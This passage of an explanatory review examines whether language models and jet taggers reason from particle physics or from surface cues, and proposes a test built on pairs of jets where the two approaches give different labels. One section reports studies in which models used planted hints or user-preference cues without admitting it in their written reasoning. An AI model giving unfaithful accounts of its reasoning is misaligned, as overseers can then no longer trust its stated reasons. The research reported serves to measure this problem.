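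This explanation fits other results less well. Zhang told the models that the physics might not match what they knew and that they must not dispute the observations. Wiemann and colleagues also warned that the laws might differ from ours. In Decay World, all 60 predictions went in the right direction, so the models had accepted the strange premise. Their errors came in calculating how much would change. GPT-5.5's failures with the ordinary inverse-square force can't be due to a strange premise, because there wasn't one.

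A different habit could still explain many of the Decay World errors. Physicists learn to think about energy whenever something slows down, and a model trained on their writing may do the same even when the data rule it out. Whether this is a habit or an inability matters on the mechanism view, because a better prompt might remove a habit. On the ability view, the models deserve less credit either way, because a model that keeps returning to the old relation can't answer what-if questions reliably.

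One way to tell the two apart would be to ask the model for both answers, first under the ordinary law and then under the altered one. A model that gets both right understands the difference, even if it gives the ordinary answer when asked only once. The same comparison would work for a jet whose W boson has an altered mass.

Another way is to include a world with unchanged physics. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a room of movable balls that obey ordinary mechanics, alongside 14 scenes that each change one law. If a model also fails in the ordinary room, its failures are at least partly due to its experiments or calculations rather than the altered laws.

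## Whether explanations and internal workings reveal the physics

A label shows what a model concluded about a jet, but not why. Researchers can look for the reason in the explanation the model writes or in the calculations inside its network. An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is what actually caused the model's answer. An explanation can be good physics without being faithful, just as a student can copy an answer and then write a correct justification for it.

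### A model that explained neutrino events

In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Neutrino Event Analysis in High-Energy Physics Experiments*, Sagar, Yankelevich and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter Meta model that accepts images and text, to sort simulated neutrino events into three classes. Neutrinos leave no trace of their own, but one that hits an atom in a tank of liquid argon can produce visible particles. In the first class, a muon neutrino turns into a muon, which leaves a long track. In the second, an electron neutrino turns into an electron, which starts a spreading shower. In the third, the neutrino remains a neutrino, so neither sign appears.

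The model labelled 87% of 10,000 test events correctly, compared with 68% for a conventional image network. It could also give physical reasons for its labels, such as the presence of a long muon track.

*Adapting Vision-Language Models for Neutrino Event Classification in High-Energy Physics* (Sagar, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the longer version of the study, compares LLaMA with a vision-only network trained for the same task. The network has the same design as the part of LLaMA that processes images, but it can't read or write. It scored 86%, and when the images had half the resolution, both models scored 85%. The ability to write about physics therefore added little or nothing to the accuracy. LLaMA's labels might depend only on visual patterns, and its explanations might come from what it had read about neutrinos.

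Equal scores don't prove this, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. But other details of the study support it. In the scored runs, the model had to begin its output with a fixed phrase and the label, so any explanation came too late to affect the answer. Removing the descriptions of the three classes from the prompt barely changed the accuracy or the explanations. Before the extra training, the model labelled every event as an electron neutrino, even when given a solved example of each class. It could presumably already describe a muon track, but it couldn't use that information to classify the images.

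Sagar and colleagues call the explanations post hoc and say they are not evidence of genuine physical understanding. No expert had yet checked whether the explanations were physically correct.

### Changing the cited feature

If a model's explanation for the label "muon neutrino" is a long track, researchers can remove the track and run the model again. If the label changes, the track mattered. If it doesn't, the explanation was unfaithful or at least incomplete, since there may have been a second reason that was enough by itself. *Position* (2026) describes the same test for written reasoning in general, in which researchers change the factors presented as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

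Erasing a track by hand could leave a gap that no real event has, and the model might react to the gap. A better test would be to simulate the event again with a shorter track and check that an equally large change elsewhere in the image has less effect. If a jet is described in numbers, changing its mass from 173 to 120 GeV also requires changing its prongs, because their momenta and separations determine the mass. Sagar and colleagues didn't report a test of this kind.

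In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such tests. An AI agent finds an odd behaviour in another model, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one example, a short computer function has two inputs called "max" and "min", but it actually picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the first input, then adds the second. For inputs of 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11. Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically as 2 to 9. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

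The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the names had caused the error. This is a clear case of a model relying on a surface feature. However, Gemma answered without writing out its reasoning first, and might have avoided the mistake if it had.

### Planted hints

The most common test of written reasoning uses a planted hint. Researchers at Anthropic gave two models questions with a hint about the answer, then checked how often the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning when they used it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. The same test on 12 open models gave rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

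*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) helps explain what such a test can detect. It sets three requirements for written reasoning:

- It is sufficient if it determines the answer.
- It is complete if it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- It is necessary if changing it would change the answer.

If a hint changes a model's answer but doesn't appear in its stated reasoning, that reasoning is incomplete, though the rest of it may still have affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also argues that the steps must be causally relevant, because logically correct steps can be unrelated to what produced the conclusion.

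*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested necessity and sufficiency in 16 frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. How a model was trained predicted its faithfulness better than its size did, as in the hint tests on open models.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent results in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They tested 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They planted cues about a user's preference, such as a political leaning, in either the user's message or a tool's output. Some cues stated the preference outright, and others only implied it, for example through the user's browsing history.

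When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor it. Every model mentioned this less often when the cue was only implied, and less often when the cue came from a tool rather than a message. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1. Misunderstanding the cues probably doesn't explain these results, since all 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference more than 80% of the time.

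This could matter for jets, because an agent that analyses a data file also gets its information through a tool. If the file's name contained "ttbar", the usual shorthand for a pair of top quarks, the agent might classify the jets from the name and then mention only prongs in its explanation. But Gema and colleagues studied tailored opinions, and a calculation may depend more on the written steps than those opinions do.

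Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now show users only a summary of their newest models' reasoning, so outside researchers can check whether the summary mentions a hint but not whether the full reasoning does.

### When the written steps affect the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a small model had solved correctly, put an error into one step of the written solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. With Gemma 2, the final answer was wrong in 4% of cases on school arithmetic, 22% on exam questions from many subjects and 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the arithmetic, Gemma usually carried on as if the error weren't there.

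Jia and Mu's result shows that the written solution to an easy problem can be a poor guide to how the model got its answer. Their conclusion that written reasoning is largely decorative on easy tasks is a little too strong. Gemma still had access to the original question, so it may have worked out the correct value again without writing this down, which is a sensible way to deal with an error.

A jet with all the textbook signs is probably an easy case of this kind for a frontier model. A good written explanation of the jet's label would then be weak evidence of mechanistic reasoning, and the same caution applies to GPT-oss's reasoning about supernovae in Sfaradi's test. Explanations of harder jets should be more informative. However, the three models that Jia and Mu tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the one trained specifically for reasoning was less likely to carry an error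 through to its answer.

### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read a quantity from that list,

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b ,$$

where $\hat y$ might be the estimated jet mass. Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit some of the jets, then test the formula on others. The network itself doesn't change. The usual score is

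$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2} ,$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\bar y$ its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

A high probe score shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. A tagger's input contains the particles' momenta, which determine the mass, so a probe might recover the mass even if the tagger didn't use it to choose a label.

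An intervention tests whether a network uses a piece of information. Researchers change some of the network's internal numbers, or switch off part of it, and see whether the output changes. For example, if removing the information about mass changes the labels, the network was using it.

Jia and Mu found that probes on Gemma 2's internal activations could predict fairly well whether it would follow an inserted error. But pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found didn't change Gemma's behaviour. Pushing them along eight directions changed its behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where it had followed the error. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model isn't using the information, because a network can hold the same information in several places.

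Jia and Mu also show how a probe can mislead. One probe's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75.0% after they improved the labels it had to predict, because much of the original score had come from a pattern in the faulty labels.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap between reading a network's internal activity and explaining what the network does. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe this activity in a model, and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Claude did no better with the tools than with the text of the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included that causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

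### Inside a small jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied probes and interventions to a small Particle Transformer with 1.3 million parameters. They trained it on 200,000 simulated jets to separate top jets from ordinary ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.979. All the jets had transverse momenta between 550 and 650 GeV.

The table shows how well linear probes could read several observables. The C, D and N observables combine the momenta of groups of particles with the distances between them. The first column of scores is from before the network had compared any particles with one another.

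| Observable | What it is sensitive to | $R^2$ at the start | $R^2$ after one layer | Highest $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | total mass | 0.862 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| $C_2$ | two prongs | 0.670 | 0.915 | 0.945 |
| $D_2$ | two prongs | 0.639 | 0.839 | 0.845 |
| $N_3$ | three prongs | 0.374 | 0.756 | 0.804 |
| $C_3$ | three prongs | 0.303 | 0.648 | 0.672 |
| $\tau_3/\tau_2$ | three prongs | 0.310 | 0.465 | 0.581 |

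The mass could be read almost at once. The two-prong observables were easier to read than the three-prong ones, even though a top quark that decays to quarks produces three prongs.

Rai and Ganguly intervened on the network by switching off attention heads, the parts that combine information about each particle with information about the others. The network has 16 heads, and switching off the most important one typically reduced the odds the network gave to "top" for real top jets by a factor of more than four.

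They then kept only the six most important heads, and the AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.953. They describe this as 97.3% of the full performance, but guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the six heads keep about 94% of the full performance. Eight of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well, so the chosen set is not unique.

The results of another set of interventions are less reliable. Rai and Ganguly copied the output of single heads from a run on normal jets into a run on scrambled ones, then divided the effect by the total effect of the scrambling. But scrambling hardly changed the network's average output, so they were dividing by a number close to zero. The results from switching off heads don't have this problem.

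Of the four attention heads for which Rai and Ganguly report figures, three gave the most weight to pairs of particles with a large combined mass. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the network had simplified its task to finding the heavy two-prong system formed by the two quarks from the W boson inside the top jet.

### Physics or a shortcut

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish interpretability, which is about how a model's structure produces its output, from explainability, which is about how that structure relates to scientific knowledge. In this result, identifying six important heads answers an interpretability question, but the claim that they detect a W boson is about explainability and needs its own evidence.

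That evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The two-prong observables were easier to read before the network had compared any particles, and the gap between $C_2$ and $N_3$ was widest at that point. The two-prong observables may simply be easier to calculate. Four of the six heads also distinguished top jets from ordinary ones more by three-prong patterns than by two-prong ones. Rai and Ganguly suggest that three-prong patterns determine which particles the heads attend to, but that the heads pass on mainly two-prong information.

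The preference for heavy pairs doesn't single out the W boson either. If the three quarks from a top decay have negligible mass, the masses of the two pairs that include the b quark satisfy

$$m_{bq_1}^2 + m_{bq_2}^2 = m_t^2 - m_W^2 \approx (153\ \text{GeV})^2 .$$

At least one of these pairs must therefore have a mass of 108 GeV or more, well above the 80 GeV of the W pair. In the top jet worked through earlier, the W pair was the lightest of the three. A head that responds to heavy pairs would respond to pairs containing the b quark at least as readily as to the W pair.

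A more direct test would be to remove only the information about the W pair and see whether the labels change. Rai and Ganguly didn't run this test, so their W-boson interpretation is plausible but not established.

If the network does detect W bosons, it is relying partly on physics and partly on a shortcut. A W boson is a real product of top quark decay, unlike the hospital marker in the X-ray study. But the training data contained only top jets and ordinary jets, so the network could separate them without also detecting a b quark. Giving it jets from W bosons alone would test this, because a network that relied only on the W would classify many of them as top jets.

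Even a network that found all three quarks wouldn't necessarily be reasoning from the decay. It may have learned a pattern without learning the physics that produces it. If the W had a different mass, this network couldn't take the new value as an input and would need new training data.

### Taggers that depend on the simulator

A tagger can also learn artifacts of the program that simulated its training jets. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, trained many taggers on jets from Pythia and tested them on jets from both Pythia and Herwig. The more complex taggers, including the Particle Transformer, tended to have the highest AUC on Pythia jets, but they lost more of it on Herwig jets than simple observables chosen by physicists did.

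They then used two networks to estimate the share of quark jets in a mixture of quark and gluon jets. The large network had the higher AUC. The last column shows the estimates corrected for differences between the two simulators.

| True share (%) | Network | Pythia jets (%) | Herwig jets (%) | Herwig jets, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | large | 49.0 | 29.6 | 52.9 |
| 50 | small | 50.4 | 33.6 | 47.8 |
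| 25 | large | 25.3 | 12.5 | 30.5 |
| 25 | small | 25.8 | 15.7 | 26.8 |

Both networks' estimates were accurate on Pythia jets and far too low on Herwig jets. Gambhir and colleagues call the large network biased after the correction and the small one unbiased. For the 50% mixture, the two networks' errors were similar in size, but the small network's error was less statistically significant, mostly because its estimates vary more. The 25% mixture gives better evidence of a difference, since the large network was off by 5.5 points and the small one by 1.8.

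Dependence on the simulator may be a sign of shortcut learning, but it could also occur in a tagger that relies on a real physical difference. Pythia and Herwig use different approximations for how quarks and gluons turn into hadrons, and such a tagger would do worse if the size of that difference varied between the two programs. In either case, the extra accuracy partly reflects how closely the tagger fits Pythia, and the score on Pythia jets alone can't show how much.

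### Physics inside language models

These findings about specialist taggers do not transfer to language models. The Particle Transformer and a language model share a basic design, but the tagger starts from momenta and learns only from labelled jets, while a language model learns mostly from text, so it might not look for the W boson even if every tagger did. Researchers can use the same methods on language models, but they need access to a model's internal numbers, which the makers of closed frontier models don't give to outsiders. No one seems to have published an experiment that alters these numbers while a language model labels jets.

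Sulc and Connor (2025), in *QCD in Language Models*, describe their tests of small open models as probing, but they measured perplexity and didn't examine the models' internal values. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, and it is low when a model predicts a text well.

They also found that the models correctly matched gluons to the strong force and W and Z bosons to the weak force. The results for electromagnetism were less clear, although it is the most familiar of the three forces. Llama 3.2's preferred values for quark masses shifted with the wording of the prompt. The model was right about the top quark's mass but less certain about the masses of lighter quarks. Some of that shift could be legitimate, because the mass physicists quote for a light quark depends on the definition and energy scale they use.

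A model could pass these tests by remembering which words go together, so they can't distinguish the surface view from the mechanism view.

In *One Generator, Any Process*, Bahl, Plehn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's representation of a process can help predict what the process produces. Their network, built around small Qwen language models, reads a description of a collision, including which particles go in and come out, and generates the momenta of the outgoing particles. They trained it on 1,352 processes and held back another 139.

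The results were scored by training a classifier to tell generated collisions from correctly simulated ones. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart. For the unseen processes, the median AUC was 0.61 when the networks received a list of incoming and outgoing particles, and 0.59 when they received a full description of the Feynman diagrams. Networks that received only an arbitrary number for each process did much worse, even on the processes in their training data.

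One process not in the training data was the production of two top quarks and a Higgs boson from two gluons. The network had been trained on the version that starts from a quark and an antiquark, in which the motion along the beam is lopsided. Its output for the gluon version was correctly symmetric, but it had also been trained on many other gluon processes with the same symmetry, so it could have learned to associate the symmetry with gluons. It failed to reproduce a subtler feature, the distribution of the top pair's mass near the minimum mass, where its output resembled the quark version.

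Qwen's success on unseen processes may come from the structure of the descriptions rather than from what it had read about physics. A much smaller network with no language training, given the diagrams directly, was less accurate overall but did almost as well on unseen processes as on familiar ones.

Bahl and colleagues found a clearer failure in a simpler experiment. They trained networks on collisions in which the Z boson had a mass of 80 to 90 GeV or 100 to 110 GeV, then asked for collisions at 95 GeV. A network given the mass as a number put the mass peak in the right place, but one given it as text misplaced the peak, and its predicted masses zigzagged as the requested mass rose. The researchers suspect that it relied mainly on the last digit. If so, it had learned to match the written form of the number instead of treating it as a mass.

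## A jet test on which the views predict different results

No one has run the test proposed below. It relies on conflict items, which are cases where the checklist and the physical mechanism give different labels.

Ordinary jets are unlikely to show whether a language model understands the physics or matches surface features, because six standard observables can reproduce nearly all of a deep network's decisions about them. *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2020) compared a deep network that read images of jets with a combination of six such observables. Given a random W jet and a random QCD jet, the two methods agreed 97% of the time on which one looked more like a W.

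### Fresh jets

JetClass is public, so a model may have seen some of its jets or learned their typical values. The testers should simulate new jets. To make JetClass, Qu and colleagues used MadGraph to produce and decay the heavy particles, Pythia to add radiation and form hadrons, and Delphes to imitate the detector. Anyone can run the same programs with unpublished settings.

The settings should change what a typical jet looks like. For example, the rule of thumb for QCD jets gives a 25% higher mass for a radius of 1.0 than for 0.8. The prompt has to state the radius and the momentum range, because a physicist would need them too.

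Half of the jets should come from Herwig instead of Pythia, to check whether a language model depends on the simulator, as the taggers tested by Gambhir and colleagues did.

### Three forms of the same jet

The model receives each jet in three forms, each in a new session:

- **Observables:** the jet's mass, momentum, charge and particle count, the $\tau$ ratios, any displaced tracks, electrons or muons, and the momentum and position of each prong.
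- **Particle list:** the measurements of every particle, with no tools.
- **Particle list with code:** the same list, plus the ability to write and run programs.

In the JetClass format, each particle comes with four numbers for energy and momentum, a charge, a type, and four numbers for its track's displacement. A jet of 40 particles therefore has 400 entries.

If a model scores 65% with observables, 30% with the list, and 63% with the list and code, its main problem is arithmetic, because the physics is the same in all three conditions. If it scores 30% in all three, arithmetic is probably not the main problem. If it does well only with observables, it may not know which quantities to calculate, which would be a gap in its knowledge of physics.

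The list contains more information than the observables, so the testers should train a specialist tagger on each kind of input and compare the model with the tagger given the same input.

The programming environment shouldn't include labelled jets, internet access or a jet simulator. With Pythia, for example, the model could simulate an altered top quark and look at the result instead of working it out.

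### A heavier top quark

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses a similar idea with images. It analyses how people and neural networks labelled pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The label shows whether the person or network relied on shape or texture.

For jets, the prompt could say that the top quark has a mass of 250 GeV and that all other masses are unchanged. At a transverse momentum of 800 GeV, the opening-angle rule then gives

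$$\Delta R \approx \frac{2 \times 250}{800} \approx 0.63 ,$$

compared with 0.43 for a real top quark. The jet mass should be near 250 GeV instead of 173 GeV, but the jet still contains a W boson at 80 GeV. On average the W takes a share $\tfrac12(1 + m_W^2/m_t^2)$ of the momentum, which is 55% here and 61% for a real top quark. Its two quarks are therefore about 0.36 apart instead of 0.33. The change moves the b quark's prong outwards and hardly affects the other two.

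Physicists already simulate jets like this. *Mass Unspecific Supervised Tagging (MUST) for boosted jets* (Aguilar-Saavedra, Joaquim and Seabra, 2020) uses simulated jets from invented particles with masses between 30 and 400 GeV, each kept below $p_T R/2$ so that the decay products would fit in the jet. For a jet with transverse momentum $p_T = 800$ GeV and radius $R = 0.8$, the limit is 320 GeV, so the heavier top quark's decay products would fit.

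A single jet of this kind is not yet a conflict item. It has three prongs, displaced tracks and no electron or muon, so it still has three of the four usual signs of Tbqq, and someone counting signs would probably still choose that label. The test therefore needs pairs of jets, such as this invented one:

| | Jet A | Jet B |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass (GeV) | 250 | 173 |
| Pair masses (GeV) | 80, 165, 170 | 80, 105, 112 |
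| Prongs | 3 | 3 |
| Displaced tracks | in the prong outside the 80 GeV pair | in the prong outside the 80 GeV pair |
| Electron or muon | none | none |
| Usual signs of a top quark | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Jet A comes from a heavy top quark, and jet B is a QCD jet that looks like a top jet. QCD jets like B are rare, but the testers can simulate millions of QCD jets and pick them out. The model has to say which jet came from a top quark. A model that uses the checklist would choose B, while one that reasons from the mechanism would choose A.

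A model that guesses randomly would score about 50% on these pairs, while one that follows the checklist would score close to zero. A score far below 50% would therefore be evidence of checklist matching rather than confusion.

Each pair also needs an ordinary version, in which the top quark has its real mass and the QCD jet has a mass of 250 GeV. A model that fails both versions has a problem that the altered mass didn't cause.

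A model could pass the heavy-top pairs by replacing 173 GeV with 250 GeV and changing nothing else. A harder item gives the top quark a mass of 70 GeV, which makes it lighter than the W boson. The top then can't decay to a W with the W's normal mass, so no two prongs can have a pair mass of 80 GeV. A model that updates the jet mass but still requires two prongs with the W's mass will reject every real top jet.

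Some conflict items should keep the real laws of physics, because a model might fail the items that change those laws out of a habit of correcting strange premises. The top jet at 1,500 GeV, whose W prongs merge, is a good choice for an item that keeps the real laws.

### Equal colour factors

Another altered law gives quarks and gluons the same colour factor, instead of 4/3 for quarks and 3 for gluons. In the simplest approximation, both then radiate equally. The formula for the mass cut in *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* depends only on the two colour factors, and gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, when they are equal. Particle count would also lose most of its power, because *Casimir Meets Poisson* shows that, in the same approximation, the average and spread of a suitable count of emissions both depend on the colour factor.

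A little separation between quark and gluon jets would remain. *Looking inside jets* (2019) lists three corrections to the simple picture. The correction for multiple emissions is proportional to the difference between the colour factors, so it would vanish. The correction for energetic emissions at narrow angles would remain, because it also depends on whether the particle is a quark or a gluon. Jet charge would still help too, since quarks are charged and gluons aren't. A good answer would therefore rely less on particle count and more on jet charge.

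This item is harder to simulate than a heavier top quark. In a theory like QCD with $N$ colours, the ratio of the factors is $2N^2/(N^2-1)$, which is always more than 2. Equal factors would require quarks with the same kind of colour charge as gluons, so the testers would have to change the simulation program itself. It is simpler to give the model a count of emissions drawn from a chosen distribution.

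### Why to score probabilities

Suppose quark jets average four independent emissions and gluon jets average nine. A gluon jet is then ten times as likely as a quark jet to have exactly nine emissions, so if the two kinds are equally common, a jet with nine emissions has a 91% probability of coming from a gluon. If the colour factors were equal, both kinds would average nine emissions and that probability would be 50%.

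The model should give a probability for each label, because its choice of label alone can't show whether it has understood this change. In the altered world, half of the jets with nine emissions come from gluons, so a model that always answers "gluon" for these jets is right as often as any other. The testers can score the model with the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the true label, and lower scores are better. On these jets, a model that gives "gluon" a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that still gives it 91% scores 1.25.

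Probabilities also show partial success. If a model's probability for jet B falls from 95% to 55% when the top quark's mass changes, the model has partly accounted for the change, even though its label stays the same. Conversely, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models can choose opposite labels while giving nearly the same probabilities, such as 49% and 51%.

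A model's stated probabilities may be too confident in general. The ordinary version of each item helps, because the testers can measure how much the probability changes from that version as well as its final value.

### Controls

**Renamed variables.** The prompt calls the jet mass "x1" and gives its formula. A model that reacts to familiar names will do worse. Without the formula, renaming the variable would also remove information about what it measures.

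**Irrelevant features.** The prompt adds an event number or the jet's direction around the beam, neither of which depends on what started the jet. Turning a jet about its own axis shouldn't change its label either, but it can, even with a trained model. When Zhang and colleagues trained PaliGemma without first turning the jets to a standard orientation, the model gave rotated and mirrored copies the same label as the original only 84% of the time. With the standard orientation, it did so 99.6% of the time.

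**Missing inputs.** With no data about the jet, the score should fall to 10%. Without the displaced tracks, a model should confuse Hbb with Zqq more often but still recognise most Hqql jets. The prompt should mark the displacement as "not measured" instead of giving it as zero, because zero is evidence against a b quark. Zhang and colleagues could black out panels without this problem because they trained a separate model for each combination of panels.

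**Shuffled labels.** The testers randomly reassign the true labels among the jets and grade the same answers again. The score should be about 10%, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how much it varies by chance. A score that stays well above 10% means the grading is faulty.

**Mixed jets.** Zhang and colleagues also replaced one panel of some images with a panel from another jet. After training, their best model identified the replaced panel 99.75% of the time. It may have done this without using any physics, because all four panels use the same map and a panel from another jet wouldn't line up with the rest. A numerical version of this test would combine the mass of one jet with the prongs of another. The prongs largely determine the mass, so a model that calculates the mass from them should detect the mismatch.

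### Comparing errors jet by jet

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can get different jets wrong. Geirhos and colleagues measure how far their errors overlap with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} , \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) .$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of jets that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance if their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$. Kappa is 1 if they fail on exactly the same jets and 0 if their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

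A shallow decision tree, trained on ordinary jets described by the same observables, can stand in for the checklist. It applies a few yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether the jet mass is above 140 GeV. The model is also compared with physicists who see the same numbers.

In this invented example, the model, the tree and a physicist each label 70 of 100 jets correctly, so we would expect any two of them to agree by chance on $0.49 + 0.09 = 58\%$ of the jets.

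| Compared with the model | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement (%) | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 62 | 22 | 16 | 84 | 0.62 |
| Physicist | 52 | 12 | 36 | 64 | 0.14 |

The model's errors are much closer to the tree's. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of cases on which one classifier copies the other's results, when the two are equally accurate. The model's errors are what we would expect if it had copied the tree's results on 62% of the jets and been right or wrong independently on the rest.

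Similar errors don't prove a similar method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same output. Some QCD jets look so much like top jets that the tree, the physicists and the model will all misclassify them. The most informative jets are therefore those on which the tree and the physicists disagree.

The physicists will also disagree with one another. In the vision experiment in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), kappa for pairs of people averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Several physicists should therefore label the same jets, so that their agreement provides a benchmark. A second language model would be a poor substitute because nearly all pairs of models choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

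With ten classes, kappa counts two different wrong labels as agreement. Goel and colleagues' version avoids this by comparing the probabilities for each label. Kappa also can't be high when the accuracies are very different, and it is zero if one classifier is always wrong. The tree will get nearly every heavy-top pair wrong, so for conflict items it is better to count how often the model gives the checklist's answer.

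### How many jets

If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its score on $n$ jets has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 60% accuracy, a test of 400 jets has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so the score will usually be between 55% and 65%. Halving the error would take 1,600 jets. Splitting 400 jets among ten classes leaves 40 in each, with a standard error of 7.7 points, which is too large to conclude much about a single class.

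Testing the same jets in both conditions makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a model scores 60% with the usual variable names and 56% with renamed variables, on 400 jets each time. If the two conditions used different jets, the difference would have a standard error of 3.5 points and could easily be due to chance. If they used the same jets, the difference would depend only on the jets whose result changed. If 28 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

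The 100 jets in the example are too few to estimate kappa precisely, so its true value could easily be zero rather than 0.14. Klein and colleagues found that kappa's 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials, and tasks on which accuracy is about 75% and no higher than 90%. At one minute per jet, 1,000 jets would take each physicist about 17 hours, which is probably the most time-consuming part of the test.

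### What each view predicts

| Measurement | Surface view | Mechanism view | Ability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jets | High score | High score | Any score, since it doesn't measure understanding |
| Heavy-top pairs | Far below 50% | Far above 50% | The score on ordinary jets is a poor guide |
| Top quark lighter than the W | Rejects top jets for lacking a W pair | Accepts them | Some models pass the heavy-top pairs but fail here |
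| Equal colour factors | Still confident that a high count means a gluon | Close to 50% from the count alone | Some models explain the change but keep the old probabilities |
| Adding code to the particle list | Helps on ordinary jets only | Helps on conflict items too | Helps with calculation more than with explanation |
| Renamed variables | Score falls | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Errors on ordinary jets | Closer to the tree's | Closer to the physicists' | No clear prediction |

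The ability view makes weaker predictions about any one model, but a test of many models could count against it. If 15 models ranked in almost the same order by accuracy on ordinary jets as they did on the conflict items and what-if questions, accuracy would be a good substitute for measuring those abilities separately.

The model should answer each item twice, once with only a short answer and once with room to reason first. It may follow the checklist in its short answers and the physics when it reasons first. That result would support the mechanism view about what the model can do and the surface view about what it usually does.

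### Could a longer checklist pass?

A model might pass the heavy-top pairs with one more rule on its checklist, such as "the jet mass matches the top mass in the prompt". In *Meta-learning and data augmentation for mass-generalised jet taggers*, Dolan and Ore (2021) show how much a single rule can achieve. They trained networks to recognise jets from a hypothetical particle, the Z′ boson. A network trained at a mass of 150 GeV was only slightly better than guessing at 600 GeV, mainly because the prongs were farther apart. They then rescaled every jet so that its particles were on average 0.1 from the most energetic one. After this change, networks trained at low masses worked well up to 600 GeV without having to learn the relation between angle and mass that the physicists knew.

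Passing one kind of conflict item is therefore weak evidence, so the test needs several kinds. Rescaling the angles wouldn't help when the colour factors are equal or the top quark is lighter than the W. If the testers vary six quantities, such as four masses, the lifetime of b hadrons and the ratio of the colour factors, and use 20 values for each, there are 64 million possible worlds, too many for any list of typical values to cover. Rules that covered them all would have to calculate the signs from the six quantities, which is mechanistic reasoning even if the rules are called a checklist.

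The objection still partly holds, because a model could use $2m/p_T$ correctly without being able to derive it. The test should therefore include changes for which no paper gives a ready-made formula. For example, the top quark might decay to a charm quark and an invented neutral particle of 60 GeV that decays to two gluons. The model would have to work out that two broad prongs should have a pair mass of 60 GeV and that the displaced tracks should be in the other prong. The testers should keep these decays secret until they have tested every model, because developers could otherwise add them to the training data.
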